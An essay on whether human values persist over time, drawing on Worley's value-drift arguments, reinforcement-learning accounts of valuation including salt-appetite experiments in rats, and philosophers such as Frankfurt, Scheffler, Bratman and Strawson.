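In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley qualifies his claim that preferences come after decisions. He says this isn't entirely true because self-aware agents such as humans can observe their preferences, which then influence their decisions. By then he used "values" to mean the inputs to decisions and "preferences" to mean the regularities that an observer finds in the resulting actions. What he calls preferences in 2020 are therefore roughly what he called values in 2019, so the concession applies to his earlier argument.

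It weakens his view more than he seems to think. Suppose Ruth notices at 31 that she hasn't eaten meat for a year and starts calling herself a vegetarian. The label describes the past year's dinners, but it can also affect the next year's. When a waiter recommends the steak, she says "I'm a vegetarian" without thinking about pigs. Unlike a map of the continents, a map of footpaths can change what it describes. Walkers cut across a field for years, a surveyor marks their route, and later walkers cross there because the map shows a path.

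Worley could reply that only the momentary thought Ruth has when the waiter speaks influences her. But she has that thought because she remembers something about herself from one restaurant to the next, and such a memory is a disposition that can last for years. Steiner's comments imply that even a low-level description has to include that memory. If a person uses a model of her own preferences when she decides, a complete account of her brain must describe how it computes that model. The model might be wrong, and her brain may represent its own values as little more than a hypothesis.

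How much people's self-image matters to a choice depends on the value involved. Few people consider their self-image when choosing cake over biscuits, but many do when the choice concerns their religion, honesty or vegetarianism. They also have the most reason to adopt a flattering self-image in those cases, whether or not their past acts support it.

### The "true self"

Psychologists have found that people readily treat moral values as a lasting core. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols ran five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to who someone is. They asked participants to imagine changes to a person's mind, such as a drug altering a single trait. Participants considered moral traits the most important. They also gave memory a fair amount of importance, but gave perception about as little as purely physical traits.

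In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to think someone's behaviour reflects this core, or "true self", when they themselves consider the behaviour morally good. Their own values therefore affected their judgments. A vegetarian might say that Ruth's concern for pigs shows who she really is, and a butcher might say the same about her longing for lamb.

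This supports part of Worley's story. If people see a lasting core in someone partly because they approve of it, their confidence is weak evidence that it exists. But these experiments measured what people believe about the self, and didn't follow anyone over time to see whether their values lasted. People may be too quick to see lasting values and still be right about many of them.

### Idealised values

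A commenter also objected that people who fear value drift are thinking of a person's idealised values, which Worley's formal model leaves out, rather than their current opinions and habits. On this view, which the commenter attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ruth's values don't drift when she reads about pig farms and changes her mind, because she has moved closer to what she would have concluded anyway. If a cosmic ray altered her brain and she stopped caring about suffering, that would be drift. So her opinions could change every year while her idealised values stayed the same.

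Worley answered that if "value" is a confused notion, "idealised value" is probably more confused, because it is even further from what is happening "on the ground". He is nervous about basing policies on what may be only a product of our reasoning. That distance isn't much of an objection by itself, since we know exactly what a frictionless slope would be even though nobody has ever seen one. The objection becomes serious if nobody can say which kind of reflection is ideal.

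The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has doubts of this kind. He imagines a robot with a slot in its software that contains its goal of making paperclips. We could make the robot more intelligent and check the slot to see that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, wishes and habits that defenders of idealised values hope reflection will turn into something definite. Since a person has no definite set of values before she reflects, we can't tell good reflection from bad by asking whether it preserves her values.

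Giving Ruth all the facts may not be enough. She might reach different conclusions depending on which books she read first, and the facts alone don't determine how much her friend's feelings matter compared with a sheep's. We could let her present attitudes determine the right kind of reflection, but she may be torn about that too, or trust a kind that would mislead her. We could instead use the kind she would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular. It also excludes very little, because thorough brainwashing could convince her that the brainwashing was a good idea. Carlsmith gives the milder example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Should an altruist's ideal reflection include reading it? Afterwards he would say that it had helped him see the truth, but we would expect him to say that even if it had corrupted him.

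Carlsmith doesn't conclude that idealised values are useless. Different ways of reflecting might agree about a good deal, and he thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. This suggests that if nearly every sensible way of reflecting would have led Ruth to care about animals, whether she started reflecting at 20 or at 40, she had the concern in idealised form throughout, even though she gave pigs no thought at 20. Where the ways of reflecting disagree, there may be no fact about whether a change of mind was drift.

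### Is an accidental value worth keeping?

Worley also advises that if effective altruists stop being altruistic, we should "let them drift". He reasons that conditions in their lives caused them to care, and those conditions may change. He expects the movement to gain about as many people as it loses, and he thinks we should respect people's wish to make up their own minds. It would trouble us if someone arranged incentives to keep racists racist despite contrary evidence, so he thinks it should also trouble us when people do the same for altruists.

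The claim that values are only labels isn't enough to support this advice, just as it isn't enough to show that persistence doesn't matter. The advice doesn't depend on the label claim either, since someone could think that values are real and lasting and still want people to be free to outgrow them.

A commenter objected to the point about causes in particular. Every value has a cause, so the point can't help us tell which values are worth keeping. The advice follows only if we also assume that a value isn't worth preserving if events could have given the person a different one. On that assumption, no value is worth preserving, including not wanting to kill people. The commenter added that the winner of a race doesn't agonise over the possible worlds in which someone else won. Similarly, Ruth can admit that she might never have picked up the article about pigs and still care about them.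 The accidental origin of her concern doesn't settle whether she should protect it against her future self.

Worley replied that he hadn't meant to say what anyone should do. He only found opposition to value drift strange, and suspected that it came from attachment to present values and fear of impermanence. But he also wrote that he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift, since minds settle on values that are useful in their surroundings. That is hard to read as pure description. Suppose Ruth moves to a cattle town where she loses friends by refusing beef, and within two years she eats it happily. Her new values suit the town, but she has learned nothing new about cattle. The comparison with racists doesn't cover her change, because it concerns people who would change in response to evidence.

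Another commenter compared the advice to the idea that arguing is pointless if the laws of nature already determine what everyone will think. Arguing is one of the things that change people's minds, and Ruth's efforts to hold on to a value likewise help determine whether it lasts. Worley answered that he had become less confused about values since writing the post, though he still thought there was something unnecessary in the worry.

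In a separate exchange about value drift, someone living in the San Francisco Bay Area described caring less about extreme differences in wealth after seeing them every day. The change felt like getting used to something rather than thinking it through. Worley suggested that new conditions had changed only how the person's values were expressed, not the values themselves. If the values had changed, he wrote, the person wouldn't be worried. That may well be true, but it assumes that the person still had a value that their everyday feelings no longer reflected.

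## Does the brain store values or work them out afresh?

If the person in the Bay Area still had a value that their everyday feelings no longer reflected, something in their brain must have kept it. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how animals and machines learn from good and bad results, suggests what that might be, because it separates what a learner receives at a given moment from what it keeps.

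### Reward and the estimate of what is coming

Reward is a number the learner receives at a particular moment, and the reward function is the rule that sets it. An animal's reward function might give a positive number for sugar on the tongue and a negative one for a burn. Immediate reward alone gives the learner no reason to wait for something better, so it also keeps an estimate, for each situation, of how much reward is likely to follow. Sotala (2016) explains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a situation has a high value if the learner can reliably get from it to situations with high reward. For example, a bus stop gives no reward itself, but it has a high value if the bus goes to a beach the learner enjoys.

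The full set of estimates is called a value function. "Value" is a technical term here, and these estimates may or may not have much to do with Ruth's caring about pigs.

A standard way to learn the estimates is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the learner applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the learner has just left, s′ is the one it has just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) is the estimate for s, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected. The learning rate η (eta), also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single prediction error moves the estimate.

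Suppose Ruth starts a new job, and her estimate for standing at the canteen door is 2. She goes in, waits ten minutes in a queue (r = −1), and ends up in front of a plate of dal, for which her estimate is 5. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 0.2. The step was worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the error is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. Her new estimate for the door is 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3. It went up before she had eaten anything, because of her estimate for the dal, which could itself be wrong. If every lunch goes the same way, her estimate for the door will reach about 3.3 after ten visits and level off at 3.5.

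A brain meets too many situations to keep a separate number for each. More plausibly, it keeps weights for features and combines them when it needs an estimate. The original 2 might have come from weights of 3 for lentils and −1 for crowds. Ruth's brain produces the 2 only when she reaches the door, but the weights are presumably the strengths of connections between neurons, which stay in place overnight. These weights could be the lasting part of Worley's valence functions.

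### Concepts with feelings attached

A weight for crowds is hardly a value in the everyday sense. Sotala asks which of the things a brain stores are values, and answers that they are concepts.

Sotala starts from evolution. Animals can't observe how their actions affect the number of their descendants, so natural selection gave them rewards for things that had usually helped. An animal then learns faster if it groups together situations that lead to similar rewards, even when they look different. A DeepMind program trained to play Atari games did something like this in *Space Invaders*, where it gave similar internal representations to some screens that looked different but were likely to lead to similar scores. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value these situations for their own sake.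 The brain records how good or bad the situations are at least partly in the feeling that comes with the concept.

On this proposal, Ruth's value at 30 might be the concept of cruelty to animals, together with a bad feeling. The concept covers a bacon sandwich, a fur collar and a lorry full of pigs, which look nothing alike. It can last for decades while the feeling varies with the circumstances, just as a familiar street can feel threatening to someone walking alone at night. The feeling can also spread to earlier steps in a chain of events. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest the zoo. Temporal-difference learning would have the same effect, because it updates the estimate for each situation using the estimate for the next one.

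Sotala thinks that a list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them, which matter when the world changes. American law used to give landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every aeroplane flight would have involved countless trespasses, so Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. If we knew only that landowners preferred unlimited height, we couldn't tell whether the change would hurt them. If we also knew that they mainly wanted to use their land undisturbed, we could see that it took away little they cared about. Similarly, if we know which concept lies behind Ruth's refusals, we can guess what she will think of meat grown from cells.

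It is hard to say which feelings count, because wanting something and liking it depend on distinct brain processes. An addict can therefore crave a drug without enjoying it. Sotala focuses on liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Brain research can't settle the choice on its own, because it is partly a judgement about which values deserve attention.

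Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gives the present moment a larger role. In *Valence & Normativity*, he attaches valence to the thought a person is having now rather than to what the thought is about. The thought "I'll go to the gym, as I resolved to" may be attractive while "I'll go to that cold, loud gym" is repellent, although both are about the same trip.

According to Byrnes, people's desires seem steady because the brain learns to guess the valence of thoughts. Sometimes an innate drive, such as the drive to eat when hungry, sets a thought's valence directly. Otherwise the brain guesses the valence from what similar thoughts had in the past, and the guess becomes the valence. He calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the thought of pigs in a shed has felt bad to Ruth a hundred times, her brain guesses that it will feel bad again. Unless some drive interferes, the thought does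 feel bad, which strengthens the guess for next time.

The guesses attach to the concepts in a thought, and Byrnes roughly models the thought's valence as a weighted sum over those concepts, much like Ruth's estimate at the canteen door. Liking a concept is then a learned rule of thumb that the more a plan involves it, the more likely I am to want to carry out the plan. But people take the valence for a property of the thing itself. If Byrnes likes the moon, it seems cool every time he looks at it, which he compares to the illusion that the light in a fridge is always on. This resembles Worley's charge of reification, but the mistake is about where the value is. The learned rule stays in the brain even when nobody is thinking about the concept, just as the fridge has a lasting switch that turns on the light whenever someone opens the door.

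Byrnes himself uses the word "values" differently, to mean what people say when we ask them what their values are. A man who says "I care about my family" is mostly responding to the thought of saying it, which includes how he will come across. So the values people profess depend heavily on how they like to see themselves. Those values could stay the same for years without much affecting what anyone does. Byrnes thinks a man can sincerely value being a good friend and still be a bad one, as long as he feels guilty about it, denies it, avoids the question or finds an excuse.

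### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Temporal-difference learning changes an estimate of value only through experience. If brains relied on it alone, an animal that had learned to hate something would keep avoiding it until it had a better experience with it. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this prediction in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*.

Researchers put twelve rats, one at a time, in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever always came out before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The water went into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, because rats usually won't drink anything that salty. Another lever came out before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves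 against the opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings of levers with liquids, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage. None of the rats had been short of salt before. The next day the rats saw the levers again, but no liquid came. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went straight to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

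The rats didn't taste the very salty water again until after this test, and then they mostly responded with the tongue movements rats make when something tastes good. Several days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the salty water in the meantime.

A stored estimate can't explain this. Suppose training had left the salt lever with an estimate of −4. It would still have been −4 when the lever first appeared in the test, so the rats should have backed away. They couldn't have learned to like the lever during the test either. With no liquid, r is 0 and nothing follows, so with η at 0.2 the first showing would raise the estimate only to −3.2. More showings would bring it closer to 0 but never above. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that such an estimate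 contains only a value. It doesn't record what the lever predicts, so a change in the rat's body can't affect it.

The alternative is that the brain keeps a model of what leads to what, and uses it to work out values when it needs them. But if the rats had only remembered how good the salty water was, they would still have avoided the lever, because all their memories of the water were unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever brought back the taste itself, and that the rats' brains evaluated this taste afresh based on what their bodies now needed.

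They describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). The pull of a cue is r + log κ + γV(s′), where r is now the value learned for the cue and κ (kappa) represents the brain's present state. If that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value does not change. If κ rises to 1,000, its natural logarithm is about 6.9, and a learned value of −4 becomes 2.9 (taking V(s′) as 0). But if κ boosted every cue, the other two levers would have become more attractive too. The formula works only if the brain applies κ to salt in particular, which requires it to remember which lever goes with salt.

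So at least two things lasted while the value of the lever reversed. The rats still remembered that the lever meant saltiness, and they were disposed to find salt good when they were short of it, even though they never had been before. Recordings from rats' brains fit this. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a taste of salt normally lowers the activity of certain dopamine neurons below its usual level, but in rats short of sodium it produces peaks even higher than those for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such effects by giving a learning program a drive that tracks how far the body is from its proper balance. The same rule then produces different rewards for salt from day to day.

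Stored values also affect behavior. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned to work for salt didn't work harder for it when they became short of it until they had tasted it again in that state. Dayan and Berridge think it makes sense for a brain to use both methods. A stored estimate is available at once but slow to correct, while working a value out takes a lot of computation but responds immediately to new circumstances. The two methods can give different results, so a brain may evaluate the same thing in two ways at once.

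It isn't clear how far the result extends to people's principles. The researchers who recorded the dopamine neurons know of no other food that changes from punishment to reward with the state of the body. Weaker shifts are common, though. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of warmth, which is more pleasant when we are cold. But Ruth's concern for pigs doesn't obviously depend on what her body needs, so the result in rats probably bears more on her craving for lamb than on her refusal to eat it.

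### Valence as steering

The rats' brains treated salt as good because their bodies needed it. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) extend this idea in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, proposing that valence signals to an animal whether things are getting better. Simple animals find food by taxis, or steering by a gradient, such as a smell that gets stronger in one direction. They hypothesize that brains later used the same machinery to regulate the body's internal state, including its temperature and energy supply.

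In their model, the reward at time t is

r(t) = d/dt log ρ(z(t); β(t))

where z is the animal's position, ρ (rho, in place of their own symbol) is how much there is at that position to attract it, and β (beta) represents how much each attraction matters given the body's present needs. Because of the logarithm, only relative change counts. Going from 10 units of food smell to 20 gives the same total reward as going from 100 to 200. As long as the animal's needs stay the same, the reward is largest when it heads straight up the slope, half as large when it moves at the same speed 60 degrees off course, and zero when it stops.

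A worm that sits still in the richest patch of food therefore gets no reward. This kind of valence couldn't be a lasting value, since it doesn't even reflect how good the worm's present position is. The needs that shape the slope last longer, but they change as the worm eats.

Sennesh and Ramstead add that in mice and humans, learned predictions about the long run also affect behaviour, so we can't infer the present slope from what a person does. They therefore chose to model the roundworm *C. elegans*, which can connect cues from different senses but not cues that occur at different times. This makes the worm convenient for studying steering, but it lacks the ability Ruth would need to hold a value for ten years. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that functions of this general kind could also capture the desire to keep a promise, but they acknowledge that a model of humans would have to include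 much more. So far they have only outlined a model of the worm.

### Values as the brain's best summary

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on alignment, think the brain treats reward as evidence about values. People often talk as if they could be wrong about what they value. For example, someone might say, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but then I tried it." In the usual picture of reinforcement learning, reward trains her to avoid legal work. Wentworth and Lorell think she also has beliefs about her values, and revises them much as she revises other beliefs.

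In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell claim that these beliefs are about human values, which are fictional in the way Harry Potter is. He doesn't exist, but readers know a lot about him, and this helps them predict what he will do. Wentworth and Lorell also imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle, which doesn't exist anywhere else. A viewer can recognise the squirgle when it comes back, expect a shiny spot on it to still be there later, and discover a scratch she had missed. On their account, reward signals are the screen on which we see our values. A person's values are real exactly to the extent that many of her reward signals can be summarised as the product of one consistent set of valuations. This resembles Dennett's criterion for real patterns, but the data are signals inside the brain.

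This claim could also turn out to be false. Wentworth and Lorell grant that if reward signals can't be summarised in this way, the sceptic about values is right. They don't measure how well the summary works.

Their view distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If one squirgle turns into another on the screen, the squirgle has changed. If the viewer notices for the first time a patch that was there in earlier scenes, only her beliefs have changed. They count ageing and pregnancy among the causes of real value change, because the body's rewards are different for a long time afterwards. By contrast, someone who wants power and is surprised by how squeamish she feels about trampling on people has probably learned something about values she already had.

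On this view, whether Ruth's values changed depends on how she would have felt at 20 if she had seen inside a pig shed. If she would have been just as upset, she already had the value and discovered it later. Wentworth expects such discoveries to be more common than real changes in values. He admits that this is hard to check, because people don't carefully distinguish the two when they describe their pasts.

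A commenter argued that it would be misleading to say the rats stopped hating salt and began to value it, because they had valued their bodily balance all along. The reply was that we should choose whichever description summarises the rewards better. "Salt is good when sodium is low and bad otherwise" covers every day of the experiment, including the last, when the attraction faded. It seems simpler than two changes of value, so by this standard the rats' underlying value persisted.

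### Discovering a value or acquiring one

Wentworth and Lorell had set out their view in an earlier post with the example of escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries them and enjoys them, then hears that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. She knows that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, which explains the disgust, so she treats it as weak evidence about what she values.

The same reasoning applies to a wet path. Suppose it rains on three nights in ten, a sprinkler independently runs on three nights in ten, and either is enough to wet the path. If the path is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 30%. Ruth could likewise reason that if an inherited liking for fat explains her craving for lamb, the craving is little evidence of whether she really values eating it.

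One commenter found this use of "learning" very strange. If he expects a food to be excellent and it disappoints him, then in his view he has learned about the food. If he likes escamoles the first time he eats them, there may be no answer to whether he always liked them. He also thought that a teenager who grows out of an ideal changes her values, as wine changes when it matures, rather than gradually revealing what they always were.

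Another commenter replied that a person can have a lasting way of forming likes that would lead him to enjoy escamoles in most normal circumstances. This disposition can exist before he has heard of the dish. The answer works well for foods that people like at the first bite, but it is less convincing for tastes that take years of practice, because the practice may create the disposition. Upbringing raises a similar problem. One reader imagined a child who learns to find dutiful work rewarding because her friends have a puritan work ethic. With different parents, she might have learned to get the same satisfaction from puzzles. Her rewards would fit a consistent set of valuations either way, but that doesn't show she was discovering values she already had.

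Wentworth and Lorell think we should treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the signal, just as a viewer who sees half the television screen suddenly turn blue concludes that the set is broken, not that half the squirgle has become a blue rectangle. But as another commenter pointed out, some people say that they love the drug and want more of it, while others say that it has hijacked their brains. Both may feel the same urge. On the commenter's account, they differ in whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug feels good or bad, which may depend, for example, on what their friends would think. This affects what they do, since the person who endorses the urge will make plans to get more. But that feeling is itself another evaluation, and it doesn't tell us which signals are faulty.

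The commenter's other example is an allergy pill that makes someone increasingly tired. At first she resents the tiredness because she has work to finish. Eventually she decides she doesn't care about the work and wants to sleep. The pill is the same, but she has begun to treat its effect as her own wish.

The reply to this commenter was that the drug and the thought of oneself pursuing it produce different rewards, so the brain can represent them as separate parts of what the person values. That describes someone who craves a drug and hates craving it, but it gives us no reason to think that the person who loves the drug is mistaken. When a reader of the earlier post argued that no evidence could settle such disagreements, Wentworth accepted that the reward signals might not settle them. He compared a person's values to the temperature of a gas in a statistical model, which stays uncertain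 even if we know how fast every particle is moving. But that uncertainty is tiny, whereas in the drug case we remain uncertain whether something that may dominate a person's life is one of her values at all.

### Values in the list of options

All these accounts work only if the brain has already divided the world into situations, because V(s) is the value of a situation s. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that how people draw these divisions is part of what they value.

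Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks she should keep meat and dairy apart, and feels nothing when she mixes them. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may end up with a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or mild?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds some of her old values, in the way she divides up her options.

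People's divisions don't only reflect values located somewhere else, because they have other sources too. Aronowitz accepts that a robot's divisions would only reflect such values if its designer first decided that it should escape from mazes, and then chose the most useful map for that purpose. Anyone who knew the goal, the mazes and the robot's limits could work out the map. But nearly all people treat going indoors as the start of a new event. Language also seems to make a difference. In one study, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction. A person's own past may matter as well. Redrawing the divisions after every change of heart would take a lot of work, because she would have to translate everything she had learned using the old ones.

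Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether past values survive in this way. It is also doubtful whether "meat or dairy?" is still a value once Masha has stopped caring about the answer, even if the question guides her choices. Aronowitz would call her ambivalent, and thinks she could resolve the ambivalence by changing either how she divides her options or what she explicitly values. Someone who thinks the question is only a leftover habit would say Masha has nothing to resolve.

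Ruth at 40 is a similar case, except that she has never rejected her old value. When she wonders what to cook, she chooses between lentils, beans and eggs, and doesn't consider lamb. A brain scan at that moment might show no bad feeling about meat, because she isn't thinking about meat.

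## Can a person value something for only a moment?

Several philosophers reject the view that valuing is a mental event, as a craving is. On that view, Ruth stops valuing animals when she chooses between lentils, beans and eggs without thinking about meat, and starts again only when somebody mentions bacon. Valuing may be more like waltzing, which nobody can do for only an instant because a waltz takes several steps. If so, even a complete list of what is going on in Ruth's mind at one moment would leave out her values.

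A value could exist while nobody feels it, or be about the distant future, and still be brief, so neither feature proves that values persist. A disposition such as fragility can be brief. A glass would be fragile for only a second if a glassblower took it out of the furnace and put it straight back. Similarly, a thought about the next century can be over in half a second.

### Wanting to go on wanting

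Harry Frankfurt argued in *The importance of what we care about* (1982) that a desire can last only an instant, but caring about something has to last longer.

1. A desire can exist at a single moment. In a phrase that Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, quotes from him, it has "no inherent persistence".
2. To care about something is to guide oneself by it.
3. Guiding oneself takes some steadiness over time. Someone who cared for a single moment would be no different from someone acting on impulse.
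4. So nobody can care about something for only a moment.

Frankfurt says that a person who cares about something necessarily thinks of herself as having a future. As Rousse explains, Frankfurt thinks caring consists in what someone is prepared to do, and isn't mainly a feeling or a belief.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*, gives an example of wanting without caring. Someone has an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. She is willing to act on it but wouldn't mind if it vanished. When people care about something, they also want to go on wanting it, at least until they reach the goal. They feel that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and they tend to refresh it if it fades. Ruth at 31 might notice that photographs of pig farms no longer upset her and make herself read about the farms again.

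Wanting to keep a desire doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, because that want can also be momentary. Suppose the smell from a grill gives Ruth a desire for lamb and a wish always to want lamb, and both are gone a minute later. The first premise allows this. The argument therefore depends on the premise about guidance, which is plausible but requires valuing to last only a short time. Suppose a man sees a child fall into a canal, jumps in and pulls her out. Her safety guides his actions for perhaps two minutes. Even if he never thinks of her again, it would be odd to deny that he cared.

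Caring also probably doesn't require a wish to go on caring. A woman may wish she could stop caring about a man who left her, and still worry when he is ill and feel glad when he finds work. Frankfurt could reply that she disowns these desires, as he thinks people can do even with powerful ones. On his view, a father who suddenly feels an urge to shoot the son he loves has no reason at all to do it, because he doesn't identify with the urge. But the woman's concern is nothing like a stray urge, and most people would call it caring. Frankfurt also doubts that other animals can reflect on their own desires, so his account excludes a dog that has waited by the door for the same person every evening for ten years, even though its attachment may have lasted longer than many human commitments.

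Frankfurt has described a commitment, which is what the commitment test in the first section is meant to identify. Commitments can last for decades, and people make an effort to maintain them. But plenty of what people care about lasts without that effort.

### A readiness for many feelings

Samuel Scheffler gives a different account in his essay "Valuing", which he summarises in *The Afterlife* (2012). On his account, to value something is normally to have a group of connected attitudes. Ruth at 30 believes that the lives of pigs are valuable. She is liable to feel emotions about them that depend on how they are faring, and she experiences those emotions as deserved. She is also disposed to treat certain facts, such as that a pudding contains gelatine, as reasons to do one thing rather than another. Garthoff, in a review of *Equality and Tradition*, which contains the essay, notes that valuing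 in this sense doesn't reduce to desiring a thing or to believing it valuable.

A single moment reveals little about what a person values, because valuing something involves different emotions in different situations. If a farm closes, Ruth feels relief. If a lorry of pigs overturns, she feels dread and then perhaps grief, and if a friend jokes about it, anger. She can't feel all of these at once about the same pigs, because they suit different events, but she can be disposed at one moment to feel each of them when it fits. In her 2020 lecture *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir describes valuing as an attitude that grounds emotional and motivational dispositions that are stable across time and circumstances. She also speaks of a vicarious experience of valuing something. If Ruth watches a good film about a chess champion, she may experience for two hours what it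 is like to value chess, but she doesn't value it herself, and she doesn't care about it the next morning.

Still, valuing may not have to be stable for long. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, describes Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time until he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching the matches in pubs and reading about the players. When Spain scores in the final, he is frustrated and thinks his frustration is entirely appropriate. Kubala argues that Rafael can value football even if he still denies that it is worth anything, much as people can value a trashy television show without finding anything good to say about it. If so, valuing depends on the emotions and dispositions on Scheffler's list, not on the belief.

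Perhaps Rafael values only the excitement in the city. Kubala suggests that the best way to find out is to see whether he keeps following matches after the tournament. If he does, he probably values football. But this tests what he valued, and losing interest wouldn't prove that he never valued football. Someone can be devoted to a game for three weeks and then lose interest, just as someone can be fluent in a language for a year and then forget it.

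In Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Peta eats an ice cream sandwich to win a bet. She also thinks such sandwiches are delicious and (wrongly) a better source of vitamins than any fruit, but she would rarely get one for those reasons. Peter comes to the same shop every Sunday because he thinks the sandwiches are good, and he would be upset if he had to stop. Zhang calls Peta's attitude "one-off valuing" and doubts that it is valuing at all. This doesn't show that valuing must be stable, because Peta's tendency to want a sandwich when there is a bet on might be perfectly stable, as Zhang acknowledges. If her friends renewed the bet every day for a year, she would eat 365 sandwiches and still not value them. She lacks a connection between her opinion of the sandwiches and her wish to eat them, and Rafael could have had such a connection for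 only two weeks.

Scheffler's account therefore delivers a disposition, and leaves open whether Ruth has it for a month or a lifetime.

Scheffler also asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He expects that few people would be indifferent, though they would experience none of the destruction. So people value things other than their own experiences. The news would distress them while they were alive, but only because the later event mattered to them. He also thinks many would lose their enthusiasm for work such as cancer research, where success may be far off and most of the benefit comes later still. From such reactions he infers something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last.

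On Frankfurt's account, a person who cares about something wants her own desire to last, while on Scheffler's, she wants the thing she values to last. Suppose Ruth could take a pill that would end her concern for animals and close every factory farm. She has a reason to take it on Scheffler's account and some reason to refuse on Frankfurt's. If she took it for the animals' sake, few people would say that she hadn't really valued them. So a person can value something enormously without caring much whether she goes on valuing it.

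### Plans that reach into next year

Michael Bratman, in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), starts from the fact that people make plans. People don't have time to work out every choice from scratch, and they can't cooperate with someone who might do anything tomorrow. So they settle some questions early, fill in the details later, and don't reopen a settled question without a good reason. A policy is a plan for a kind of occasion, such as Ruth's policy of not eating meat. She can also have a policy about her own desires, such as not counting a craving for lamb as a reason when deciding what to order.

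Bratman wants to explain why a policy like that represents where Ruth stands and the craving doesn't, even though the craving may be stronger. His answer uses a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, on which Ruth is the same person at 30 and at 40 because of psychological ties between the two ages, such as memories of earlier experiences and intentions she later carries out. One function of plans and policies is to create and support those ties. A policy about which desires to count helps make her one agent over time, and this gives it the authority to determine where she stands, as long as she isn't torn between it and another policy of the same sort. In related work Bratman treats at least one kind of valuing as having such a policy.

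Like Frankfurt's argument, this one leads to a commitment, but it gives a better reason for wanting one. Ruth needs to get through a dinner without arguing the whole question again, and her friends need to know what they can cook for her. She doesn't have to be attached to her desires. She could even keep the policy after her reasons changed, for example if she adopted it to protect her heart and later kept it out of concern for pigs.

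However, a thing can fail to do what it is for and still be that kind of thing. An acorn is for growing into an oak, but an acorn that a squirrel eats was still an acorn. Similarly, if Ruth adopts a policy at noon and drops it five minutes later after reading something alarming, she had a policy for five minutes, even though it was about the years ahead. Bratman's argument shows that policies normally last, and that people would have little use for them if they didn't.

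### Lives without a story

In an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine *niin & näin*, Marya Schechtman compares a person's identity to a piece of music. Both unfold over time, so no single instant contains the whole. If a value is like a theme in such a piece, a single moment can't contain it, just as a single note can't make a theme. What Ruth felt at 20 would then belong with what she does at 40 partly because of how one led to the other. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein similarly asked why it sounds so strange to say that someone felt deep grief for a second.

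Grief also shows why the feeling needn't stay constant. In *One Life to Lead* (2025), Scheffler asks why it is right for grief to subside when the person is still dead. He answers that the mourner has a life to lead, and that the reasons for leading it gradually regain their force. A widow who weeps less in the third year than in the first month needn't love her husband any less, because the way her grief changes over time is part of her love for him.

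People can make up stories about their lives afterwards, and Worley suspects that lasting values in general are made up this way. Some people also say they live without a story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that all normal people experience their lives as a story and the claim that they ought to. He distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future, from "Episodic" people, who have little or no such feeling. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He knows that he has a past as a human being, and he remembers parts of it, but he has no sense that the self he experiences now was there then, and he takes little interest in his life as a narrative.

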